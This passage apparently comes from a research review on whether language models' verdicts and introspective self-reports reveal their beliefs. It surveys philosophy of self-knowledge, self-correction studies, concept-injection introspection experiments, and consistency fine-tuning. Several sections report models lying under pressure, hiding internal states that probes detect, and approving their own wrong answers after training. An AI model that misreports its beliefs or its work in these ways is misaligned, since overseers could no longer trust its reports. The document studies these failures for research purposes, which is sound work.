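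The outside check must also be independent, and Titelbaum observes that philosophers have said little about what that means. For models, Lu and colleagues' results suggest that independence can be roughly measured by how differently the two systems answer.

### Looking at the world instead of inward

The self-model objection starts from Levinstein and Herrmann's remark that a model asked about its beliefs probably doesn't look them up. If a model has no record of its beliefs, its statement "I believe William T. Freeman was born in 1955" may be only a guess about what a speaker in its position would say.

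The best reply comes from philosophers who study how people know their own minds. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans considered how someone answers when asked whether he thinks there will be a third world war. He attends to "precisely the same outward phenomena" as he would if asked whether there will be one, rather than searching his mind for a belief. Richard Moran later argued that a rational person must be able to report a belief about something by considering only that thing. Philosophers call this the *transparency* of belief, because we look through the belief to the world.

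Alex Byrne spells out the reasoning in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (Byrne and Boyle, 2011):

p

Therefore, I believe that p.

Anyone who infers "I believe that p" from p will be right, because anyone who reasons from p already believes it. The inference still looks like a terrible argument, since many things are true that I don't believe. The conclusion is true even when p is false. A man who trusts his fortune-teller, and concludes that he believes he will meet a beautiful stranger, is right about his belief however silly it is. The method works only for oneself, since I can't infer that André believes it is raining from the fact that it is. It requires no special faculty for monitoring one's own mind, only the abilities we use to find out about everything else.

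If people know their beliefs in this way, Levinstein and Herrmann's remark is much less damaging. A model asked whether Freeman was born in 1955 only has to work out when Freeman was born. That question is about the world, so the model's answer can express a belief without a self-model that records the belief. The model doesn't need a self-model to answer "Do you believe p?" either, provided that it answers by considering whether p is true.

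The reply has weak points when applied to language models. The guarantee in Byrne's argument covers only people who *believe* p, but a model can write "p" as part of a role or to deceive. If it then adds "so I believe p", the addition is no more trustworthy than the "p" before it.

A model might also answer the question about belief without evaluating p. If a developer trained it to say that it is a computer program with no beliefs, it could give that answer whatever it believed about Freeman's birthday. A tester can check for this by asking both "is p true?" and "do you believe p?" about many statements. Where the answers diverge, the answer to "is p true?" is probably the better guide to what the model believes, because training about how a model should describe itself affects it less.

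### A present verdict and an earlier belief

Transparency has an important limit as a way of checking past statements, because considering whether p can create a belief that wasn't there before, as Gertler (2011) points out in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*. Suppose someone asks whether my toes are wiggling, and I find out by trying to wiggle them. I can then truthfully say that they are, but I haven't learned whether they were wiggling when I was asked. Similarly, if someone asks whether I believe it is raining and I look out of the window, I report a belief I have only just formed. Byrne accepts this point, saying in a footnote that examining the evidence now doesn't establish what one believed earlier.

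Gertler argues that people who want to uncover a belief they already had must use only evidence they already had. Most adults have never considered whether there are bicycles on the moon, but they would deny it at once from what they know, and the denial reveals something that was true of them before they were asked. For a language model, this means the tester should turn off web search and add no documents or hints to the prompt.

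Reasoning is harder to control for. Gertler imagines Lucy, who has long believed that she will marry her partner, Schroeder. Someone asks about their future at a moment when she is worried about money. His poor prospects come to mind, and she says she doubts they will ever marry. Gertler loosely based the case on a study by Timothy Wilson and Dolores Kraft of people who had to give reasons for their feelings about a partner. The participants tended to give reasons that were easy to put into words, and often changed their attitudes to match.

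A model that reasons in writing before giving its verdict could similarly form a new view as it reasons. Reasoning first usually improves calibration, so the procedure that gives the best verdict on p may be a poor way to find out what the model believed when it made an earlier statement.

A person's verdict can differ from the belief that guides their action, even at the same moment. Gertler's example is Nick, who sincerely says that spilling salt is harmless, but whenever he spills some, he feels doomed and throws a pinch over his shoulder. He will never discover this superstition by considering the evidence about salt. He would do better to imagine spilling some and notice how he feels. A tester should likewise observe a model's decisions, because in Yamin and colleagues' study these contained information missing from the model's reports.

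Yang and Jia's experiment shows that a model's verdict on an earlier answer can differ from its internal state when it gave that answer. They studied mistakes such as naming Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York. When models did not retract these mistakes, probes tended to score them as true, even though the models contradicted them when asked separately. Someone who relied on the separate question would conclude that the model knew the answer was wrong when it gave it.

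How well a present verdict reveals an earlier belief depends on where the belief was held. A model's weights stay the same between the statement and the question, so a verdict is a fairly good guide to general knowledge stored in them. It is a worse guide to something the model concluded during a conversation. Unlike Gertler's toe-wiggler, though, the tester can replay the conversation, stop it just before the statement, and ask about p there as many times as they like. The question still changes the model's activations, but the text that led up to the statement is the same.

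### The regress

The regress objection is the simplest. A verdict is generated text, so if generated text needs checking, we have to check the verdict, then check that check, and so on without end.

The objection fairly describes what happens when a model's answers are checked only by the model itself. Jin and colleagues had models answer, judge the answer and revise it for five rounds, using each verdict as feedback for the next attempt. Depending on the dataset, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the answers that started out wrong were still wrong at the end, and the model judged them correct. The models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of the initially wrong answers.

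But the regress ends once we have a check that doesn't depend on the model's word. An answer key can show how often a model's verdicts are right on a given kind of question, and we then don't need another verdict to support the next one of that kind. If we still dismissed generated text as worthless after such a test, we would also have to dismiss every other source of evidence, including thermometers and witnesses, because their reports need checking too.

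We can learn from a model's bets without trusting them, even though a critic might point out that they are generated text too. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves note that generating tokens is all a language model does. But a doctor can learn from a cough, which is neither true nor false, and we can use a model's verdicts in the same way. Smolin and Wilder did this when they used stated probabilities to predict decisions.

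### Which questions the objections affect

The table shows how the objections apply to three questions that a tester might ask.

| Question | Shared errors | No self-model | Regress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is p true? | Weaken the answer as evidence about p, but much less as evidence of belief | Not a problem | Ends with an answer key |
| How sure are you? | A problem, since a model can be sure of its mistakes | A problem only if the question is about the model's own reliability | Ends with a test of calibration |
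| Did you believe p when you said it? | The model's present view of p can distort the answer | A serious problem | Ends only with evidence about the earlier state |

"How sure are you?" can mean "how likely is p?" or "how likely is it that you in particular have this right?" A model can answer the first question by weighing the evidence about p, which might include the fact that people often get the birthdays of little-known scientists wrong. A good answer to the second also requires information about the model, such as how much its training text said about Freeman. A tester can avoid the second reading by asking for the probability of p.

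A model's stated confidence and its measured certainty can both be high when its answer is wrong. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers that models gave despite knowing the right one. Between 9% and 43% of these came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. If a model's stated confidence reflects that certainty, it will be high for those mistakes too.

The question about past belief is the only one of the three that always concerns the model itself, but a correct answer still doesn't prove that the model has a self-model. When Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it had lied under pressure, its replies mostly agreed with the benchmark. It could have produced those replies by rereading its earlier statement, working out the poverty rate again, and noticing that the two didn't match. The same method would give the wrong result in the Clinton case,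 where the model would find that its statement was false and might conclude that it had never believed it. To tell whether a model is reporting an earlier state or reconstructing one, researchers need cases where reporting and reconstructing would give different answers, and where they know the earlier state independently, for instance because they put it there themselves.

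## Testing whether a self-report draws on the model's own states

To test whether models report their own states or reconstruct them, researchers have compared models with outside observers and planted states in models to see whether the models' reports change. Most experiments concern preferences, behaviour or artificially added concepts. In the experiment closest to belief, researchers asked models how strongly they represent each of two conflicting answers. Researchers disagree about what the results show.

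### Definitions of introspection

*Introspection* here means a report caused by one of the model's internal states rather than inferred from the text or from general knowledge about language models. Published definitions differ on what a test has to establish. Comsa and Shanahan (2025) require a causal connection between the state and an accurate report of it. Song and colleagues (2025) also require *privileged access*, meaning that the model has information about itself that an outside observer with the same behavioural evidence lacks. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) reports that Song and colleagues used this requirement to challenge Comsa and Shanahan's example of a model inferring its own sampling temperature.

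A model's self-report can be caused by the thing it describes even when the model has no privileged access to it. Suppose a model runs at a high temperature, writes a paragraph that wanders from subject to subject, rereads it, and says that its temperature is probably high. The temperature did cause the report, since a lower setting would have produced a more focused paragraph and a different answer. But anyone could have reached the same conclusion by reading the paragraph.

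*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) gives a strict form of Song and colleagues' requirement, in which the model's report must be more reliable than anything a third party could achieve with the same computation or less. Some limit on computation is necessary because anyone with the weights could otherwise rerun the model and look at its states directly.

A model could also know something about itself that outsiders don't, even if the state it reports doesn't cause the report. For example, a developer might train a model to prefer quiet washing machines and separately train it to say that it does. The report would be accurate, but the model would still give it if the preference were removed.

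*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) combines these concerns into four criteria. The report must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. The influence must be internal, so a model that learns about its state by reading its own output doesn't qualify, which rules out the temperature case. Finally, the model must register that it is in the state before reporting it. If a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", it may complete "I am thinking about" with "love" without recognising anything about itself.

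Singh and colleagues similarly ask for evidence of second-order computation, meaning a representation that is about another representation. They argue that accurate reports can't provide this evidence. A simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. Its reports would be reliable and have the right cause, but few people would call the rule introspective. A model's rating of a film review's sentiment also depends on its hidden states, and nobody takes that as evidence of introspection.

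How much these requirements matter depends on why someone is asking. A tester who wants to know whether a model believed a claim when making it needs a report that is accurate and meets the causal requirement, so that the answer would have been different if the model hadn't believed the claim. Privileged access determines whether asking adds anything to what the tester could learn in other ways. The requirement for a second-order representation matters most to theories of self-awareness, and a simple detector of beliefs would still be useful to a tester if it worked. Besides, a model can often report a present belief just by considering the claim, as in the transparency reply.

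### Predicting behaviour and reporting preferences

Binder and colleagues (2024) tested privileged access by having two models predict how one of them would behave. According to Singh and colleagues, after fine-tuning, a model predicted its own behaviour better than an equally informed second model could. Because the ability came from fine-tuning, the experiment is better evidence that models can learn to do this than that they do it by default.

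The model could have succeeded by simulating itself. If asked whether its answer to a question would start with a vowel, it could work out the answer internally and check the first letter. This gives it an advantage over a model that would have answered differently, but doesn't require it to represent any of its own states as such. Simulation would be a good way for a model to predict whether it will call a claim true, but less useful for finding out why it called the claim true in an earlier conversation it can no longer see.

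Models seem to have no such advantage when they report on their knowledge of language. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) asked models for judgements about language. According to Atkinson and colleagues, where a model's reports seemed to fit it better than they fit other models, similarity between the models explained most of the difference. If a model's reports fit a close relative about as well as they fit the model, they contain little information specific to that model. The same problem could affect belief checks, because two models trained on similar text will share most of their beliefs, and either could describe the other's quite well.

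Plunkett and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of shared knowledge by giving models preferences that nobody could guess. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, each choosing between items of one kind, such as condos or refrigerators. Each kind had five attributes, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each one. One buyer might care a lot about how noisy a refrigerator is and dislike large ones. The training data included choices that followed these weights, but not the weights themselves.

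In a new conversation, the researchers asked each model how heavily it had weighted each attribute. The reports correlated with the weights that best explained the model's choices, at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about refrigerators can't explain the result. Singh and colleagues call it the most carefully controlled positive result in this literature.

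This test has two limits. First, an observer who sees only one conversation can't work out the preference weights, but one who collects many choices can, as the researchers did. Second, the fine-tuning may have taught the models facts about these preferences, in which case they recalled those facts instead of monitoring their decisions. That would still be a form of self-knowledge, but it would help them report only stable traits, not what they were thinking at a particular moment.

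### Looking for a shared cause

Atkinson and colleagues used the same kind of task to look for a causal connection inside the model. They trained Qwen3-32B on choices for 100 characters and saved copies along the way. By step 1,000, the model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The researchers had never trained the model to report anything, so accurate self-report had developed as a by-product, well after the behaviour it described.

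This gave them two models that made similar choices, but only one could describe its choices accurately. For each of 32 new characters, they trained a small add-on set of weights on top of each model. They then estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to the model's choices and how much to its reports. If the choice and the report have a common cause, the parts that matter for one should also matter for the other. The similarity between the two sets of estimates, on a scale where 1 is identical, averaged 0.34 for the model that could describe its choices and 0.08 for the other.

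The two groups also differed in where the preference was active. In the accurate reporters, both choosing and reporting depended most on layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, reporting again depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49. The part of the network that produces reports seems able to use only information that reaches it early enough. An experiment with a smaller model supports this. Qwen3-14B couldn't report its preferences accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but it reported them much more accurately when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

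Atkinson and colleagues then checked the estimates by intervention. They switched off all but the parts of an add-on that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on the other task. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the add-on's effect. This result is better evidence of a shared cause than similarity alone.

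An unusual advantage of this kind of test is that the researcher doesn't need to know whether the report is true, or even be able to read it. So far it works only on groups of models. Scores varied widely among accurate reporters (a standard deviation of 0.26), so a low score isn't strong evidence that a particular model's report is wrong. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right report for unrelated reasons. In the main comparison, every accurate reporter was also built on the later copy of the model, so other effects of longer training could have contributed to the difference in scores.

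These are trained preferences rather than beliefs about the world, and a set of five numbers is much simpler than most beliefs. But the finding about layers suggests that a belief could guide a model's decisions and still go unreported if it is in a part of the network that the report can't draw on. In some smaller models (Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters), the reports ended up negatively correlated with the models' choices, and the researchers can't explain why.

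### Planting a concept

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested whether models notice when someone directly changes their activations. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activations while it read an explanation that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its network, followed by a question about whether it detected one.

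A response counted as a success only if the model said that it detected an injected thought, named the right concept, and wrote coherently. The model also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own words. In one disqualified case, Claude denied noticing anything, described its state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then corrected itself.

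Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best injection strength and the best layer, which was roughly two thirds of the way through the network. These successes aren't lucky guesses, because none of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials in which nothing was injected.

An injection might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey tested this with unrelated questions that the model normally answers no to, and the injections didn't make it say yes more often. The pattern for "dust" might also have made the model more likely to mention dust, and claiming to detect a thought might have been the easiest way to do so. Lindsey therefore told the model to name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could mention dust either way. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

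The explanation in the prompt made a large difference. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of 50 responses suggested that the model had recognised the injected concept. Training also mattered. Models that had only been pre-trained made many false reports and did no better than chance overall, and some versions trained to avoid refusals also made many false reports.

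Another experiment more directly addresses whether a model meant what it said. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's answer where it made no sense, then asked about it. Claude normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey reran the conversation and added the pattern for "bread" to Claude's activations before that point, Claude accepted the word as intentional. The text was the same both times, so Claude must have used something about its earlier state to decide whether it had meant the word. The result also shows how such a report can go wrong, since Claude hadn't chosen the word in either case. The experiment also tested only reports about intending a word, which is different from believing a claim.

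### Detecting an injection afterwards

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection was still active when the model answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could detect an injection that had already ended. They injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed a first exchange, then removed it and asked the model whether there had been an injection. They had fixed the wording of the exchange in advance, so the text couldn't reveal the answer. The only remaining evidence was in the intermediate results that a model stores for each token it reads, so that later tokens can use them.

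With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's study. The probability of "yes" was then 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. Even with this favourable prompt, a denial was weak evidence. If the chance of an injection was 50% beforehand, a "no" would lower it only to about 38%, while a "yes" would raise it to about 98%.

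Information about the injection was often present in the model even when it denied the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into token probabilities, as if the network ended there. With an injection, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. A test based only on the model's answers would have missed this.

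The model could also sometimes tell which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Under the best prompt, it identified "programming" 99.9% of the time, "death" 89% and "truth" 86%, but never identified "cats" or "bread". A random disturbance couldn't have produced that pattern.

Other results weaken the case that the model is describing a particular event. It was most accurate, at 84%, when the prompt put meaningless filler text before a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient. It did about as well when the researchers falsely told it that they had retrained its weights as when they described the injection correctly. The injections also shifted its answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, this shift was larger than the shift in its answers about injections. So part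 of the effect may be that an injection shifts any answer the model is unsure of.

The results don't carry over consistently to other models. With the explanatory document, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose to 88.6%, but Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing. A tester therefore can't assume that a prompt that helps one model report its states will help another.

### Injection or just something odd

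Singh and colleagues accept that models can detect injections but question what the models are detecting. If an injection is the only unusual event in an experiment, a model that notices any irregularity will seem to notice injections specifically. The researchers therefore added trials with no injection in which the prompt began with many instructions to be obsessed with a concept, such as sushi.

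When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", models often called these prompts injections. Gemma-3-27B did so in 48.5% of such trials, compared with 10.9% of trials with a real injection. This result alone is only weak evidence against the models' self-reports, because a model that has just been told that nothing matters except sushi might reasonably say that someone has put a thought in its mind, particularly if the only other answer is that nothing happened.

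The better test added a third option, manipulation through the prompt. Llama-3.1-70B had detected injections well with two options but did worse with three. In one version, it classified 40.2% of real injections as injections and 37.6% as prompt manipulation. It chose "injection" less often for the obsessive prompts (17.3%), so its answers partly reflected the difference, but a user couldn't rely on them. Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened.

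This weakens the claim that models recognise an injection *as* an injection, but it doesn't show that they have no access to their states. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model could represent the contents of a state accurately without knowing where it came from, much as people may remember a fact and forget who told them. They also couldn't test Lindsey's Claude models, whose activations aren't available outside Anthropic. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude models could repeat a sentence correctly and name an unrelated concept that Lindsey had injected while they read it. This suggests that they can distinguish an injected concept from the text to some extent, although Lindsey didn't ask them to identify the kind of manipulation.

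Naming the concept is a separate problem. Singh and colleagues cite a recent argument by Lederman and Mahowald that models can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying it, and then guess a common word. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' results fit this argument for "cats" and "bread" but not for "programming". Checking beliefs depends on getting the contents right, because a report that something unusual is happening inside the model doesn't show whether it believes what it has just said.

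### Measuring which belief dominates

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, study conflicting beliefs about the world. They give a model a question together with a false answer, for example that the capital of France is New York, according to the BBC. The model can then answer Paris or New York. They use only questions that the model answers correctly without the false claim, so it has the knowledge needed to reject the claim.

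They measure the strength of each candidate while the model reasons its way to an answer. They take the activation at one token and layer, and copy it into a separate run of the model on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of "x". If the model goes on to mention Paris, the activation counts towards Paris. They do this for many tokens and layers and calculate the average:

BD(b) = (1 / (n × L)) × Σ_i Σ_l ψ(i, l, b)

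BD stands for *belief dominance*, b is the candidate answer, n is the number of tokens and L is the number of layers. The score ψ(i, l, b) is 1 if the activation at token i and layer l makes the model mention b, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the researchers test 10 tokens at 20 layers, for a total of 200 activations. If 90 of them make the model mention Paris and 30 make it mention New York, the dominance of Paris is 0.45 and that of New York is 0.15, a difference of 0.30.

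The measure fell more when the prompt asserted a wrong answer than when it merely mentioned one. For Llama-3.3-70B, the median difference in favour of the correct answer was 0.61 with no false claim. It fell to 0.49 when the prompt mentioned the wrong answer, as in "Ankara is a city" before a question about the capital of Afghanistan, and to 0.21 when the prompt asserted it. The figures for Gemma-3-27B were 0.45, 0.34 and −0.35, so after an assertion the measure usually favoured the wrong answer. If the measure depended only on which words were in the prompt, the neutral mention should have had about as much effect as the assertion.

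Dominance also affected what the models answered. The researchers repeatedly added an activation that encoded the losing candidate while the model reasoned. On factual questions, this moved the model's scores for the two answers in the intended direction 67% to 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A state that helps explain and change a model's answers can reasonably count as a belief in the working sense.

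Dominance may still partly reflect how much the model writes about each answer. When a model writes "the user claims New York, but I know it is Paris", for example, the activations at "New York" and "Paris" will probably yield those same words. Averaging over the whole response reduces the effect of passing mentions, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave a full comparison with the generated text to future work.

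### Can the model report it?

To test self-report, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues sorted the dominance scores into low, middle and high, and labelled these 1, 2 and 3. They showed each model 30 questions with their labels, ten for each label, then gave it new questions and told it to reply with a number. The prompt described the number as a measure of activity in the model's "brain" but didn't explain what it stood for, so the model had to work that out from the examples.

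On factual questions, Llama got 46% of the labels right for its known answer and 54% for the false one. Gemma got 48% and 42%. Random guessing would get 33%. A second task used ambiguous pronouns, such as what "it" refers to in "The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen". On this task, Gemma got 39% and 43%, and Llama got 35% and 34%, which wasn't significantly better than chance.

The models might have learned something about the questions instead of about themselves. To test this, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues kept the text of the question the same and injected an activation that encoded the false answer. On factual questions, Gemma then rated that answer's dominance as high in 47% of cases, up from 17%, and its known answer's dominance as high in 23%, down from 35%. Llama's ratings moved in the same directions. The researchers concluded that models can monitor their own beliefs,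 though they call the evidence preliminary.

Singh and colleagues tested how much of this could be predicted from the question. They trained simple classifiers on pairs of names, such as "France" and "Rome" or "Paris" and "Rome". The classifiers received only each name's fixed starting representation, before the model had processed it in context. They had no access to the rest of the prompt, so their input did not indicate that two beliefs conflicted. The table gives the share of correct labels when all three labels were equally common in the test, so guessing scores 0.33.

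| Model | Answer | Model's own report | Classifiers given only names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Known | 0.47 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Llama 70B | False | 0.39 | 0.51–0.54 |
| Gemma 27B | Known | 0.45 | 0.52–0.53 |
| Gemma 27B | False | 0.41 | 0.48–0.50 |

The classifiers did at least as well as the models in every case. Llama's best original score fell from 54% to 39% here. Much of the original score therefore came from some labels being more common than others. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers rely on how often a name appears in text. A model's answers about famous things are probably harder to change than its answers about obscure ones, so fame alone would predict fairly well which answer dominates.

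The comparison wasn't quite equal because the classifiers learned from 450 examples while the models had only 30, so a model could have used some information about its own state and still lost. The existence of a shortcut also doesn't prove that the models used it. But the burden of proof is on those who claim privileged access, and a report doesn't meet Song and colleagues' standard if a classifier can match it with little compute and no access to the model's processing.

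### A control with shuffled labels

Singh and colleagues also used a control that looks more decisive, but on a different task. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had developed the method of teaching models to report their activations from labelled examples. They trained a probe to classify short descriptions of actions as ethical or not, then had the model predict the probe's output. A model could do this by judging the ethics of each action, without any information about its own activations.

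Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new probe still scored every description based on the model's activations, but the score was unrelated to ethics. The model's accuracy dropped almost to the level it would reach by always giving the most common label.

That removes the original experiment's evidence for introspection, but it isn't strong evidence that models can't introspect. The shuffled probe picks out an arbitrary pattern in thousands of numbers, which we have no reason to expect a model to have learned to report. A model that can't describe this pattern might still be able to describe states it uses all the time, such as how strongly it favours Paris over New York. Nobody has applied the same control to belief dominance, where Singh and colleagues relied on the classifiers instead.

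### What survives

Singh and colleagues' criticism mostly doesn't affect the measurement of dominance. Dominance still responds to the claims in the prompt, and changing dominance still changes the models' answers. The models also predicted the labels for factual questions better than chance, even on the balanced test.

The injection experiment shows only that an internal state can affect a model's report, not that the model is reporting on that state. The text was the same before and after the injection, so the change in the models' ratings must have come from the change in their activations. But if a model rates each question by some property of the names in it, injecting "New York" would alter that calculation too. Similarly, adding the pattern for "happy" might raise a model's rating of a film review even if the model never inspected its own feelings about the film.

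Another difficulty, which neither side makes much of, is that Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured dominance in a run where the model reasoned at length and then answered, while the self-report test required it to reply with a number straight away. Most of the states behind the label therefore never occurred in the self-report conversation. At best, the model was predicting how a conflict would turn out if it worked through it. This is useful, but it is closer to predicting its own behaviour, as in Binder and colleagues' experiment, than to reporting a belief it holds at the time.

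Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, argues for starting with internal states that researchers can check exactly. Many recent models contain a large number of subnetworks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. A researcher can ask the model which expert ranked highest for a particular word and check the answer against a record. With 256 experts in a layer, the model would almost never guess correctly. Geiping compares reporting such states to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, and contrasts it with introspection, for which no such record exists. A probe can't supply one, because it is itself an interpretation of the activations. Belief dominance can't either, because it depends on which layers and sentence the researchers choose and what they count as mentioning an answer.

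One of Geiping's requirements would still make a good test for belief: the report should change when the state changes naturally, even if the visible text doesn't. For belief dominance, a researcher could ask the model about the conflict right after it answers, while the stored results of its reasoning are still available. The researcher could focus on questions where the names point to the wrong label, such as a famous fact on which the model gave way. A model that relied on the names would get these wrong, and so would an outside observer who had only the question. To rule out that the model was just rereading its own reasoning, the researcher would also have to give that text to a second model and see whether it could do equally well.

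## Training a model to agree with itself and to report honestly

Developers can train a model's answers and self-reports to match, instead of only testing whether they do. This makes its later self-reports more trustworthy if the training works by making the model more accurate or more honest, but less trustworthy if it works by teaching the model to stand by whatever it said. An observer would see the same agreement in either case.

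### Keeping the pairs that agree

After measuring the generator-validator gap, Li and colleagues proposed a remedy that requires no answer key, *consistency fine-tuning*. The model answers a question and then judges the answer in a separate prompt. The developer keeps only the pairs in which the answer and the verdict agree, and trains the model to make those answers and verdicts more probable. The trained model then produces a larger set of agreeing pairs, and the developer trains the original model on those.

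In the open model Alpaca-30B, consistency rose from 65.1% to 85.9% after one round, 93.0% after two and 94.1% after three. The starting figure was higher than the earlier 59.9% mainly because the model now reasoned step by step on the arithmetic tasks. Training on all the pairs, including those that disagreed, left consistency at 63.4%, so the gain came from filtering those out. The improvement also carried over to new tasks, with consistency rising from 65.9% to 87.1% when the model rewrote text in styles it hadn't practised.

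Accuracy also improved, by an average of 14% for answers and 6.5% for verdicts, even though nobody told the model which answers were right. This is possible because agreement can act as a filter for quality. In the earlier example of independent errors, 94% of the approved answers were right, compared with 80% of all answers, so training on the approved ones is like training on a cleaner dataset.

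The filter works less well when errors overlap. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* reports acceptance rates of about 98% for right answers and 60% for wrong ones. At those rates, only 87% of the approved answers in the earlier example would be right. Weak models may not benefit at all. When Li and colleagues trained the smaller Alpaca-7B to rewrite text, its consistency rose from 61% to 82%, but the score for its rewrites fell from 61.2% to 59.8%. They suspect that its agreeing pairs contained too many mistakes to learn from.

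### Two ways to reach agreement

When an answer and a verdict conflict, training can correct the answer or change the verdict. This invented example shows both possibilities for ten answers.

| Number of answers | Before training | Training changes the verdicts | Training corrects the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | right, approved | right, approved | right, approved |
| 1 | right, rejected | right, approved | right, approved |
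| 2 | wrong, approved | wrong, approved | wrong, approved |
| 2 | wrong, rejected | wrong, approved | right, approved |
| **Agreement** | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| **Accuracy** | 60% | 60% | 80% |

Before training, 60% of all answers are right, compared with five of the seven approved answers, or 71%. If training changes only the verdicts, the model approves everything, so only 60% of approved answers are right. If training corrects answers, the user gets better answers, but the model also approves the two that are still wrong, so the user can't use the verdicts to find them.

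Li and colleagues' test also asks the model for incorrect answers, which it must then reject, so it can't pass by approving every answer. But a model could still learn to recognise the answers it gives when asked for correct ones, and approve them whether or not they are correct.

Their own figures suggest that something like this happened on one task, changing one number in a calculation so that it reached a new total. Half of the requests were for a wrong answer. If the model always gave one when asked, and all its verdicts were correct, it would agree with itself on every one of those requests, and on the other half only when its answer was right. Agreement would then be (accuracy + 100%) / 2, which gives the middle column below.

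| | Answers right | Agreement expected if verdicts are correct | Agreement measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.1% | 72% | 71.2% |
| After round 1 | 63.1% | 82% | 82.4% |
| After round 2 | 62.5% | 81% | 96.9% |
| After round 3 | 47.5% | 74% | 97.0% |

In the first round, agreement rose about as much as expected from the improvement in the answers. In the next two rounds, it rose far beyond the expected level, while the accuracy of the answers fell almost back to where it started. Most likely, the model had begun to approve its own wrong answers. This explanation rests on a rough calculation, and it is hard to reconcile with the accuracy of the verdicts, which stayed near 96%, unless that figure comes from a different set of answers.

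On trivia questions, agreement rose from 79.9% to 96.4% over three rounds, but answer accuracy rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%. Training on the unfiltered pairs raised accuracy slightly more, to 68.4%. Li and colleagues note that when one role is much stronger than the other, filtering mostly improves the weaker one, and here the verdicts improved more than the answers.

Anyone who uses a model's verdicts after such training should therefore measure again how often it rejects its own mistakes, because the rate measured before training no longer applies.

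### Training the ranking of answers

Rodriguez and colleagues, whose frequency correction separates how likely an answer is to be correct from how common the phrase is, built the correction into a training method called FLORA. Consistency fine-tuning keeps or discards whole examples. FLORA instead takes two answers to the same question and trains the generator to rank them as the validator does:

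loss = −ln σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

Here s⁺ is the generator's score for the answer the validator prefers, and s⁻ is its score for the other answer. In one version of FLORA, the score is the log probability of giving the answer when asked for a correct one, minus the log probability of giving it when asked for an incorrect one. Another version, which uses less compute, instead subtracts the log probability of the answer with no question before it. The loss is 0.69 if the two scores are equal, 0.13 if the preferred answer scores 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scores 2 lower.

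Without the correction, this loss could teach a model to use unnatural wording. Suppose the validator is slightly more confident in "myocardial infarction" than in "heart attack". Training on raw probabilities would push the model to use the medical term more often than the everyday one. With the correction, the model can still favor "heart attack", provided it would also favor that phrase where it is a wrong answer.

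FLORA uses labels for some of the answers. Extra terms in the loss make known right answers and correct verdicts more probable, and the method drops labelled pairs in which the validator prefers the wrong answer. Using labels reduces the risk of training the generator to copy the validator's mistakes, but it also means FLORA doesn't only train a model to agree with itself.

Without further training, Gemma-4-31b-it separated right answers from wrong ones on programming exercises with an AUROC of 0.729, and its generator and validator scores had a correlation of 0.22. A version of consistency fine-tuning raised the AUROC to 0.749 and the correlation to 0.49. Training on the labelled examples alone gave 0.845 and 0.29, and FLORA gave 0.942 and 0.76. Validator accuracy rose by 14 to 17 percentage points, so the extra agreement didn't come from the validator judging answers less accurately. When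 Rodriguez and colleagues left out the frequency correction, FLORA's results fell to 0.879 and 0.60.

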